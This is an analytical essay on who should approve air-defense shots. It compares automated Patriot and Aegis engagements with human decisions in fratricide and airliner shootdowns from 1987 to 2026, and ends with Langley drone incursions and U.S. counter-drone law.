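The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but it published a short summary. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft and could fire at anti-radiation missiles only in self-defense. The United States deployed up to 40 fire units, and four other countries deployed 22.

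Nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was assigned to protect, and it engaged all nine. The board counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. That outside confirmation is important because President George H. W. Bush had credited Patriot with stopping 41 of 42 Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. A congressional investigation later found that it had stopped at most 4 of 47, according to MIT Technology Review.

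During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, so the two losses were about 0.005% of sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Central Command officials had earlier claimed at least ten missiles shot down, according to NBC News. Using ten instead of nine would lower the friendly share to 17%.

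The first percentage is the risk to a single friendly flight, while the second is the chance that a given Patriot engagement was aimed at a friend. They are related as follows:

share of engagements against friends = F × e / (F × e + M)

Here F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that Patriot fires on any one of them, and M is the number of real missiles engaged. With 41,000 flights and a chance of one in 20,500, the expected number of mistaken engagements is two. With the nine real missiles, the total is 11 engagements, and 18% of them are mistakes.

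If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, friendly aircraft would have made up 0.2% of the targets, even though the computer would have been just as likely to fire on a friendly aircraft. With only nine missiles, getting that share down to 1% would have required a mistake rate of about one in 450,000 flights, about 22 times lower than the actual rate.

The flights also gave the system many more than 41,000 chances to go wrong. If all 62 fire units had tracked every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. The true number is unknown because many aircraft never came near most batteries, but the board also put the possible observations in the millions. With that many observations, a failure too rare to show up in a normal test can still happen twice in a month.

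Two mistaken engagements are too few to give precise rates. Treating the 11 engagements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the share that were mistaken. The contrast between 0.005% and 18% is still real, because it comes from friendly flights far outnumbering enemy missiles.

#### When another approver is worth having

The same numbers are useful for deciding whether to add an approver. Suppose one more person checks each proposed shot and, using the earlier illustrative error rate, approves one in ten shots at friendly aircraft and rejects one in ten shots at real threats. Assume for now that the check takes no time.

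| | Nine missiles | 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken engagements without the check | 2 | 2 |
| Mistaken engagements the check prevents | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Real missiles the check wrongly lets through | 0.9 | 90 |

With nine missiles, the check prevents two mistaken shots at friendly aircraft for each missile it lets through, which may be worth accepting, depending on what the missile would hit. With 900 missiles, it lets through 50 missiles for each mistaken shot it prevents, and few commanders would accept that.

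The Defense Science Board made the same point about Patriot's design. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for each enemy missile engaged. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

The check in the table also works only if the extra person can recognize nine out of ten mistakes. In the F/A-18 case, people at three places looked at the track, and none of them recognized the mistake.

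### Competing explanations

#### Identification

Central Command's explanation of the Tornado shootdown starts with IFF, which the Defense Science Board also listed first among the shortfalls. The board found that IFF Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, suggested that the military never gave IFF the same priority as large, visible weapons programs.

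IFF problems explain much of the Tornado case but perhaps none of the F/A-18 case. Even for the Tornado, they explain why the computer had no proof that the aircraft was friendly, but not why the computer mistook it for a missile. The board therefore also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a crew that did not know its transponder had failed.

#### Software

Both shootdowns began when Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile. The British Board wanted the classification criteria tailored to the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have reduced false alarms, but Patriot could then have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had. That risk was probably worth taking in a war with so many friendly aircraft, although the planners could not be sure beforehand.

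Coyle told MIT Technology Review that software was Patriot's main weakness. Raytheon, which makes the system, replied by citing the Defense Science Board's finding that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. Those two were identification and awareness of the surrounding air traffic. Raytheon's quoted reply left out another shortfall the board named, which included Patriot's own software and displays.

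Hawley's 2007 review contains the strongest evidence that the software problem was known. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army neither fully fixed the problem in later software nor taught operators about it. Developers assumed operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

#### Training

The British Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. The Army's board, in a passage that Hawley quotes, judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews whose training had been so limited.

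He also faults the Army for putting inexperienced people in important positions, in the batteries and at battalion level, and for rewarding routine drills over judgment. The general who asked for his assessment described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Experiments on vigilance suggest that training alone may not solve that problem.

It is hard to blame the individuals in the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they followed their training and rules. A better-trained crew might have doubted that a track near an airfield with friendly traffic was a missile. But it would still have had no air picture to check this against, and it may have had less than 10 seconds to decide.

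#### Command

McCarthy studied the Tornado shootdown using STAMP, a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst examines each level of command to find what should have enforced those limits and why it failed. This is useful here because the analysis covers more than the actions of the last operator.

The analysis finds failures above the battery as well as in it. Battalion headquarters let the battery operate with Mode 4 as its only means of identification. It did not send narrower missile criteria over the voice relay for the crew to enter by hand, though it could have. The air command's landing procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were, even though the air and land commands had exchanged liaison officers.

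McCarthy works mainly from the two published summaries, so the analysis organizes the known evidence and adds little to it. McCarthy infers some of the conclusions about the battalion from what the battery lacked. The main point is still persuasive, because higher commands could have corrected the routes, codes and criteria days before the Tornado took off, without using any of the minute the Patriot crew had to decide.

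#### Automation itself

Hawley traces the problem to what he calls "undisciplined automation," in which designers give a computer the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people without checking whether people can do them. Patriot's operators were left to catch the computer's rare mistakes at short notice. He attributes their trust in the system more to how the Army had designed it, tested it and trained people to use it than to personal failings.

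This explanation covers both shootdowns, and he made the general argument in a 1992 paper, eleven years earlier. That makes it stronger evidence than an explanation constructed afterward. It is not a precise test, because he acknowledges that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with automation but bad at predicting when or how often. Automatic mode may also have contributed to the successful engagements, so the two shootdowns alone do not show that a slower system would have done better overall.

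In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level. The Army modeled the center on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser and intended it to take the firing decision away from two people in a van. Shots at friendly forces, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. But the crews were poorly trained, so the test does not show how much of the problem came from the software, the crews or the new command arrangement.

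Both shootdowns are best explained by people accepting a wrong label that they had no independent way to check. The other causes made this more likely. In the Tornado case, a broken transponder and missing communication links kept contrary evidence from the crew that shot it down. In the F/A-18 case, matching reports and a misunderstood switch allowed the error to lead to a launch.

### Moving the decision to the Air Force

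After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took over engagement authority, a much stricter measure than keeping launchers on standby. A battery now needed the Air Force's specific approval for every shot, even in self-defense. This added another approver to the chain, and the battery could not fire if that approver did not respond.

The rule would probably have saved both aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado could barely reach its own battalion, so it would have had little chance of getting an answer from the Air Force. In the F/A-18 case, the director's order alone would not have authorized a launch, provided that the batteries also left automatic mode or kept their launchers on standby. An Air Force controller might have noticed two friendly fighters near the supposed missile, but the rule would have protected the aircraft even if the controller had been too slow.

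It would have worked the same way against a real missile, which is why Hawley judged that it took Patriot "out of the fight."

The earlier estimates for a chain of three apply roughly here, with the battery, the battalion and the Air Force controller as the approvers. The chain finishes only 2% of the time in the 12 seconds that a battery's own radar allows. It finishes 91% of the time if early warning gives it 2 minutes and each of the two calls between approvers takes 5 seconds.

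Hawley's judgment is therefore convincing for a battery that relies on its own radar, but less certain for one with early warning. Even with a 91% chance of approving each shot in time, the chance that at least one approval comes too late over nine separate missiles is about 57%. The Defense Science Board noted that the missiles in Iraq had a short range and that the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads, both of which would have further reduced the time available.

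Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but this is weak evidence that an Air Force controller could tell friends from enemies better than a Patriot crew could, because Patriot did not fire again at all.

Luck could also partly explain why no more shootdowns followed. Both happened in roughly the first 14 of the war's 30 days. At that rate, about 2.3 more would have followed on average in the remaining 16 days, and the chance of none would have been about 10% even without a new rule. The real chance may have been higher, since crews had just learned from two fatal mistakes that the computer's label could be wrong.

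The lack of launches is even weaker evidence of whether the rule was too slow. No more ballistic missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, so no controller had to answer a request before one landed. The restriction caused no apparent casualties, but a single missile that arrived while a battery waited for permission could have changed that.

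## Accidents in which people, not machines, made the decision

In five other accidents, people decided whether to fire, so leaving that decision with them does not reliably prevent mistakes like the two Patriot shootdowns. They were the crews of American warships in 1987, 1988 and 2024, an Iranian missile operator in 2020 and, according to press reports, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot in 2026. One crew failed to defend its ship, and the others fired at airliners or friendly aircraft.

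### The Stark: an hour of warning and no defense

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the U.S. frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 of the crew died. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the Stark was in international waters outside both countries' declared war zones. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure, according to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form.

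The Stark's crew had plenty of warning. An AWACS radar plane reported the Mirage at 20:00, about an hour before the attack, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The ship's combat information center later found the aircraft on its own radar and tracked it continuously. The Mirage turned toward the ship when it was 30 miles away, and the missiles hit less than five minutes later, 30 seconds apart.

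The tactical action officer expected the aircraft to pass at least 11 nautical miles away and gave little thought to an attack, although the Navy knew that a Mirage could fire an Exocet from 38 nautical miles. The captain knew the jet was approaching, but nobody told him when the ship's radar picked it up, and he went to his cabin at about 20:58. The executive officer, the second in command, stood near the tactical action officer for the last five minutes without finding out what was happening. The weapons control officer's post was empty, as was the post of the technician who operated a fire-control radar and the close-in gun, and the gun was on standby.

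Nobody asked to fire, so waiting for approval did not cause this failure. Requiring two officers to agree would have made a defense even less likely. Letting any one of several people sound the alarm, man the weapons and call the captain might have helped. The executive officer had the rank to do all of that, but he did not know a decision was needed.

Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, if properly used, could have defended it without waiting for the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The U.S. Naval Institute gives his inquiry more weight than a parallel congressional inquiry because he cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

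Still, the Mirage was within Exocet range before it made its last turn. To be sure of stopping it before it launched a missile, the crew would have had to fire at it before it had done anything hostile.

### The Vincennes: the opposite mistake a year later

After the attack on the Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the change in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. The United States also warned pilots that ignoring a request for identification could put them at risk.

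On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. Captain Will Rogers III had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, which was closing at 5 to 6 miles a minute. He needed to act before it came much closer than 10 miles, to leave room for further shots and to stay outside the range of any missile it might be carrying.

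His crew gave him wrong information on two points:

- **Identity.** The crew picked up an IFF code that it associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not sending that code. An operator had left the equipment set to the distance of the airfield, so it may have picked up another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, and nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.
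- **Altitude.** The airliner was climbing, but a member of the team reported that it was descending. Three others thought so too, though the investigators could not tell whether each had reached that conclusion independently. Some 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

The Aegis system's data were accurate. A second approver who checked the recorded altitudes could have found the error, but one who only listened to the reports would have heard several people agree on it. There may have been time to check. In the earlier model, where a person needs 20 seconds on average, the chance of finishing is 63% within 20 seconds and 78% within 30.

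Crowe argues that none of these errors changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile." It was heading for the ship from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer repeated warnings, so Rogers was in effect waiting for proof that it was harmless.

This argument is persuasive for each error alone but less so for all of them together, because an aircraft that is climbing inside a commercial air corridor and sends no military code looks much more like an airliner. Crowe also had a stake in the question. He had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, and the investigation contradicted both claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

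#### Did the Stark lead to the Vincennes?

The change in the rules is documented, and Crowe writes that commanders in the Gulf thought constantly about their duty to defend their ships. They also had the example of the Stark's captain. Thirty-seven sailors died after he waited, and the Navy accused him of "laxness" and allowed him to resign.

We can only infer how much the attack on the Stark affected Rogers. It probably made him more ready to fire, but it doesn't explain why his crew misread the plane's altitude. He also had other reasons to expect an attack, including the gunboats, intelligence warnings about the July 4 weekend, and recent F-14 flights from the same airfield.

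A new rule can produce more accidents of this kind even if nobody's judgment gets worse. Suppose a captain used to fire at contacts with at least a 50% chance of being hostile and now fires at 20%. If the captain's estimates are accurate, four out of five contacts right at the new threshold will be harmless. The lower threshold may still be right by the earlier comparison of harms, even though airliner passengers may be killed as a result.

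### Flight 752: a required approval that never came

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian forces were expecting an American counterstrike. Nobody took responsibility for several days, until Iran admitted that it had mistaken the airliner for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

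Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a series of errors. World of Aviation reports that the troops had moved the battery without realigning it, so the operator saw the aircraft coming from the southwest on a heading of 056° when its actual heading was 309°. He tried to describe the target to his coordination center but got no answer. He fired at 02:44:41 Universal Time, although the procedures required him to reach the center and receive an order first, according to the passage of Iran's report quoted by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff. He then fired a second missile, also without approval, the Jersey Evening Post reports.

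That passage gives the time he fired, to the second, but not when he first saw the target, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that he had only seconds to decide. As with the Tornado, the mistake itself would have made the time seem shorter, here because he took an airliner for a cruise missile. At the speeds used earlier, an airliner after takeoff (130 m/s) takes 77 seconds to cover 10 km, while a Kalibr cruise missile (270 m/s) takes 37.

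On paper, this was a strict approval rule that barred the battery from firing if it got no answer. It failed because it was only an instruction, and the launcher could fire without the center's consent. A lock that needed a signal from the center would have saved the airliner if the link was really down, but it would also have prevented the battery from firing at a real missile whenever the link failed.

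Outside critics accept that the operator made mistakes but doubt that those mistakes explain the disaster. *Command and Control Failures*, apparently part of Canada's forensic review, criticizes Iran's final report for examining such failures only at the level of the operator. It found no evidence of jamming and considered it possible that the command system was overloaded, as Iranian military officials had suggested. Ukraine called the final report a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth, according to Sunrise Radio's *Ukraine rejects report*.

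The doubts are reasonable, because the evidence about what happened inside the battery comes from Iran, whose senior officers look better if one man broke the rules. Overload would also be a more general problem than disobedience. An approval chain that works on a quiet day can fail during the kind of alert it was built for, if many batteries call at once. If a center handles requests one at a time, taking 20 seconds each, and ten batteries call together, the average battery waits 110 seconds for its answer and the last one waits 200.

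### The Gettysburg: three people on the ship and no veto from the carrier

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had made their first strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the ships had been fending off drones and missiles since.

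*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) is an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's redacted report. According to this analysis, the ship detected two tracks at 23:23 Universal Time, fired on the first at 23:24 and on the other about 40 seconds later. Because the times are given only to the minute, the first decision could have taken anywhere from a few seconds to almost two minutes. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) puts the shots about a minute later.

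The officer in charge of the ship's anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the captain took part, and the captain made the decision. They believed they were defending the ship against anti-ship missiles.

#### What they did not know

The Gettysburg's IFF had failed an average of 11 times a day in the week before, and five times in the last five hours. The crew did not report those last failures to the strike group. A shift change had just brought in operators who did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown."

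Operators need to know about the fault because it makes a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten doubtful tracks is a missile, which never replies, and the rest are friendly aircraft. If working equipment misses 1% of friendly replies, a track that doesn't reply has a 92% chance of being a missile. If faulty equipment misses 10% of them, the chance is only 53%. Two people who see the same empty field on the display can reasonably reach different decisions if only one of them knows the equipment is unreliable.

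The Navy still judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy's report cited "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier to land. It was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots (about 154 m/s), roughly half the speed of the slower missile in the earlier ship example.

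Some of the crew may have known the jet was friendly. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that one operator had earlier received a friendly IFF reply from the jet. By his account, another operator recognized its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He adds that somebody on the carrier said over the air defense radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through.

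These details are uncertain because Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. But they fit the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup," meaning speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

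#### A veto that nobody used

The strike group used "command by negation," which meant the cruiser could fire unless a superior objected. The Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was engaging, and one of the aircrews called, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who could have stopped the cruiser on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

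The two launches were 40 seconds apart. With that much time, the earlier model predicts that one person with a veto and a 10% error rate would stop 78% of bad shots. But the model counts time from when the person begins to judge the target, and people on the carrier first had to work out that there was something to judge. This is another reason to think the earlier veto figures are too favorable.

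Requiring the carrier's consent before each shot would have given the jets a better chance, because the carrier was already bringing them in to land. But against a real missile, the crew would have had to call another ship when they may have had less than a minute to respond. As a compromise, Shukla suggests that commanders tighten procedures when IFF and data links are known to be faulty. That would add delay when the risk of a mistake is highest, provided that somebody reports the faults.

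### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down three U.S. F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur și* (2026) reports that U.S. Central Command said in its first statement that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake. Early accounts assumed that the missiles came from the ground.

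The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing sources familiar with the first findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) relays that account. Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had recently hit an operations center at a port and killed six American soldiers. Reuters could not independently verify the story, according to the Greek news item *Wall Street Journal*, published by Zougla, and Central Command would not comment during its investigation.

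Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, reported in September that Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as lost to friendly fire. That label fits either version of who fired.

The difference matters for approval because a ground battery may have an officer, an assistant and a headquarters, while a pilot in a single-seat fighter has nobody beside him. These accounts do not establish whether a controller on the ground cleared the pilot to fire, or how long he had. If the Journal's account is right, the pilot applied one mistaken identification to the whole group, which led to three losses. Checking each missile separately would have helped little unless somebody had questioned that identification.

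### What a second approver could have prevented

The table compares the five cases. The last two columns are judgments based on the accounts above.

| Case | Time for the decision | Who decided, and what they believed | A second approver with the same data | Different data or a working link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Under 5 min from the jet's last turn | Tactical action officer; the jet would pass by | No, since nobody proposed to fire | Not needed; the crew had the track |
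| Vincennes | Under 5 min | Captain; an attacking F-14 | Possibly, by checking the recorded altitude | Yes, such as contact with civilian air traffic control |
| Flight 752 | Not given | Operator; an American missile | Unlikely at the same misaligned console | Yes, a link to a center that knew of the flight |
| Gettysburg | From a few seconds to about 2 min | Captain, with two officers; anti-ship missiles | Unlikely, since three people were already involved | Yes, working IFF, or consent from the carrier |
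| Kuwait F-15Es | Not reported | One pilot, by press accounts; enemy aircraft | Unlikely if the approver saw only the same radar contacts | Probably, such as the American flight plans |

Only the Vincennes accident offers a reasonable case for a second approver with the same data, and even then that person would have had to check the numbers instead of trusting the team. Crowe recommended something similar, with a designated officer confirming or rejecting important reports, such as a change in altitude, just before the captain fires. He also recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have given everyone the correct information without adding another approver.

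In the other three mistaken shootdowns, the useful information was probably with air traffic controllers in Tehran, on the carrier, or with the American planners of the F-15Es' mission. A second approver with that information would have helped if the shooter could have reached him. For Flight 752, the rule already required such an approver, but the communications link failed.

People were not clearly safer than a computer in these cases. The hypothetical Aegis rule described earlier fires only at tracks faster than 250 m/s and lower than 100 meters. It would not have fired at the Super Hornets or at Flight 655, which flew at about 180 to 210 m/s and well above 100 meters. It also would not have fired at a real F-14 flying as Flight 655 did, so a ship that relied on the rule would still have needed a person to decide whether to fire at aircraft.

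### Refusals to fire that nobody investigates

These five cases cannot show how often people prevent wrong shots, because each is known for ending badly. When a crew correctly decides not to fire at a friendly jet, there is usually no wreck or inquiry.

Suppose crews considered firing at 1,000 friendly or civilian aircraft and held fire 995 times. Inquiries into the five shootdowns would each find that a person had made the mistake, although people had prevented 99.5% of the possible accidents. If crews had considered only ten such shots and held fire five times, the inquiries would reach the same finding, but people would have prevented only half of the possible accidents.

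The accounts of these accidents include two cases of restraint. On July 2, 1988, the day before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Neither case shows much about how well people judge, because Crowe does not say whether the F-14 meant to attack, and Air Force Times does not report why the Gettysburg held its fire.

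By the time of the Gettysburg investigation, Houthi forces had tried to engage the Navy more than 200 times in the Red Sea campaign, and more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The ships' crews must have rejected many doubtful tracks, but the published accounts don't include a count. A fair comparison between human approval and automatic fire would need a log of every track a crew considered firing at, including what the computer would have done and what the object turned out to be.

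## Mass raids and drone incursions since 2023

Governments announce how many weapons a raid contained and how many they stopped, but they rarely publish the shots their crews refused. These announcements, together with inquiries into drones that flew over bases unopposed, show two different failures. Defenders may have only seconds for each target in a mass raid. They may also fail to fire at drones over a peacetime air base, even with days to decide, because too many offices are involved in the decision.

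### Four large raids, and who counted the hits

The figures in the last column are each defender's own, as announced at the time.

| Raid | Weapons launched | Defender's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Houthis against Red Sea shipping, January 9, 2024 | 18 drones, 2 anti-ship cruise missiles, 1 anti-ship ballistic missile | U.S. Central Command: all 21 shot down |
| Iran against Israel, April 13–14, 2024 | About 170 drones, over 30 cruise missiles, over 120 ballistic missiles | Israeli military: 99% stopped |
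| Iran against Al Udeid air base in Qatar, June 23, 2025 | 14 ballistic missiles | President Trump: 13 shot down, one left alone as harmless |
| Russia against Ukraine, September 6–7, 2025 | 810 drones and decoys, 13 missiles | Ukrainian air force: 747 drones and 4 missiles shot down or jammed |

Defenders have reasons to overstate their success, and early counts are often wrong. The Pentagon, for example, later confirmed that a missile had hit Al Udeid. The Ukrainian total, 91% of everything launched, combines 92% of the drones with only 31% of the missiles. It also includes decoys, as well as drones that jamming sent off course, which are hard to tell from drones that crashed by themselves.

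Figures for the Gulf raids of 2026 are vaguer. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, written in early March during Iran's counterattack, reports that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel and others had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles and armed drones. It does not give separate counts for missiles and drones, or the number that got through. Kuwait, also defending against the counterattack, apparently fired on three friendly F-15Es.

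In a mixed raid, the defender has far more time to prepare for the drones than for the ballistic missiles. A drone flying at 50 m/s needs more than five and a half hours to cover the 1,000 km from Iran to Israel, while a ballistic missile needs roughly 12 minutes. An attacker who wants them to arrive together launches the drones hours ahead. The defender can use those hours to clear airliners from the sky, assign sectors and decide who may fire at what, but still has to make most of the individual firing decisions at the end.

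General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crews at Al Udeid had about two minutes to succeed or fail. One person judging 14 missiles in turn would have had less than 9 seconds for each. Iran had given notice of the attack, which let the base prepare but did not lengthen the missiles' flight time.

Ukraine faces too many drones for one person to approve every shot nationally. At the 20 seconds per decision assumed earlier, 810 drones would take one person four and a half hours. That person could keep up on average if the drones crossed the border over eight hours, but if they crossed over four, the last decision would come half an hour after the last drone crossed. Local crews can share the work, but then no headquarters approves each shot.

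The announcements in the table don't include the mode in which crews operated their weapons, so we can't tell from them how many shots a person approved. As described earlier, Patriot and Iron Dome can leave much of the sorting to software. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) add in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that choosing the weapon is also a decision. They write that warships in the Red Sea beat hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. A laser would be cheaper to fire, but it must stay on each target for seconds, so a person or software has to decide the order of targets.

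### Interceptor drones and gun turrets in Ukraine

Ukraine has responded to the cost problem with cheap drones that chase attacking drones and ram them or explode beside them. Ukrainian units were using these interceptors against Russia's long-range attack drones by 2025. Radar operators usually direct a remote pilot toward the target, and the pilot finds it on a video feed and steers the interceptor to it. Some models have software that keeps the interceptor on target in the last seconds, when the video may break up.

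An interceptor drone is slower than a missile, which is partly an advantage for human judgment. Suppose the interceptor flies at 80 m/s and the attacking drone at 50 m/s. Starting 3 km apart, they meet in 23 seconds if they fly toward each other, or in 100 seconds if the interceptor has to catch up from behind. The pilot can use that time to look at the target and can still turn away, so the launch does not have to wait for a firm identification. But each pilot handles one target at a time, so 40 drones at once would require 40 pilots or software that does more of the flying.

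Automated gun turrets are meant to reduce the need for gunners. The developers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret, said in 2025 that it could find, follow and aim at drones almost unaided, and that a prototype had already shot some down. Their claim concerns only a few units and does not establish how well turrets work in a large raid or how often they pick the wrong target. The short time available to fire favors automation. A machine gun that can hit a drone at 1.5 km has at most 30 seconds before the drone is overhead, and aiming takes some of that time. A person could approve fire on one drone in that time, but probably not on each drone in a group.

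### Seventeen nights over Langley

On the evening of December 6, 2023, drones appeared over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters. More came during the month, and their number and size varied, the base told The War Zone (*Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks*). WHRO (2024), the local public radio station, reports 17 days of incursions. The Hill's *Pentagon confirms ‘incursions’ of unauthorized drones over Air Force base* relays the Wall Street Journal's account that a dozen or more drones, each about 20 feet long, arrived 45 minutes to an hour after sunset and flew at 3,000 to 4,000 feet. Nobody shot any down, and ten months later the Pentagon still did not know their purpose.

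Accounts differ on whether anyone had the authority to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no one did, and The Hill cites a federal ban on shooting down drones near bases. But according to WHRO, Langley's commander could have fired at drones judged to be a threat. A footnote in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) supports WHRO's account, stating that every American installation keeps a right of self-defense against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever its status under the drone law. The commander therefore had conditional authority, but the base reported that none of the drones appeared hostile, so the condition was not clearly met.

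General Glen VanHerck, who ran the homeland defense commands at the time, gave a fuller explanation after he retired, reported in The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Over Langley AFB Didn’t Surprise General In Charge Of NORAD*. The individual services, not he, were responsible for defending bases from drones. Their authority ended at the base fence, and it was unclear who was responsible just outside it. Base commanders also doubted that their superiors would back them if they brought down a drone that turned out to be a civilian's. VanHerck's own option was in effect a missile with a fragmenting warhead, which he did not want to fire over Virginia.

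He held one of the senior posts, so he has an interest in blaming rules and equipment, but he had told the Secretary of Defense about the same gaps two years earlier. His account also shows that permission was only part of the problem at Langley, since a sensible commander with full authority but only such missiles might still have held fire.

There was enough time to get a decision, since even an office that needed a full day to reply could have answered the first night's question before the second flight. But the fence rule could leave too little time. Suppose a drone at 50 m/s is heading for hangars 1 km inside the fence, and radar detects it 5 km outside the fence. A commander who may act at once has 120 seconds before it reaches the hangars, while one who has to wait for it to cross the fence has 20. In the earlier formula for the decision-time budget, the rule has the same effect as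 a radar with a much shorter range.

### What a base commander may do

The main law is Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which Congress passed in 2016. It lets the Secretary of Defense, and people he authorizes, track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, take it over, or destroy it with reasonable force. The drone has to threaten a "covered" facility, meaning one listed after a risk assessment and tied to particular missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defense. When practicable, the people on the base must identify or warn the operator before they jam or shoot, unless that would endanger someone.

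A nearly identical law covers the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, according to Lawfare. Both laws protect particular sites and do not give the government a general right to shoot down drones.

Much of the delay comes long before a drone appears. The inspector general's staff visited ten installations that had seen incursions and found more than 20 Pentagon documents on counter-drone equipment, some of which contradicted one another. The Pentagon's policy office and the services kept separate lists of covered facilities, and as of May 2025 the lists did not match. A base had to buy, install and test the equipment before it could ask for approval to operate it. It also had to coordinate beforehand with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio. The number of senior officials who then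 had to sign varied by service, and a large share of installations had no approval to operate.

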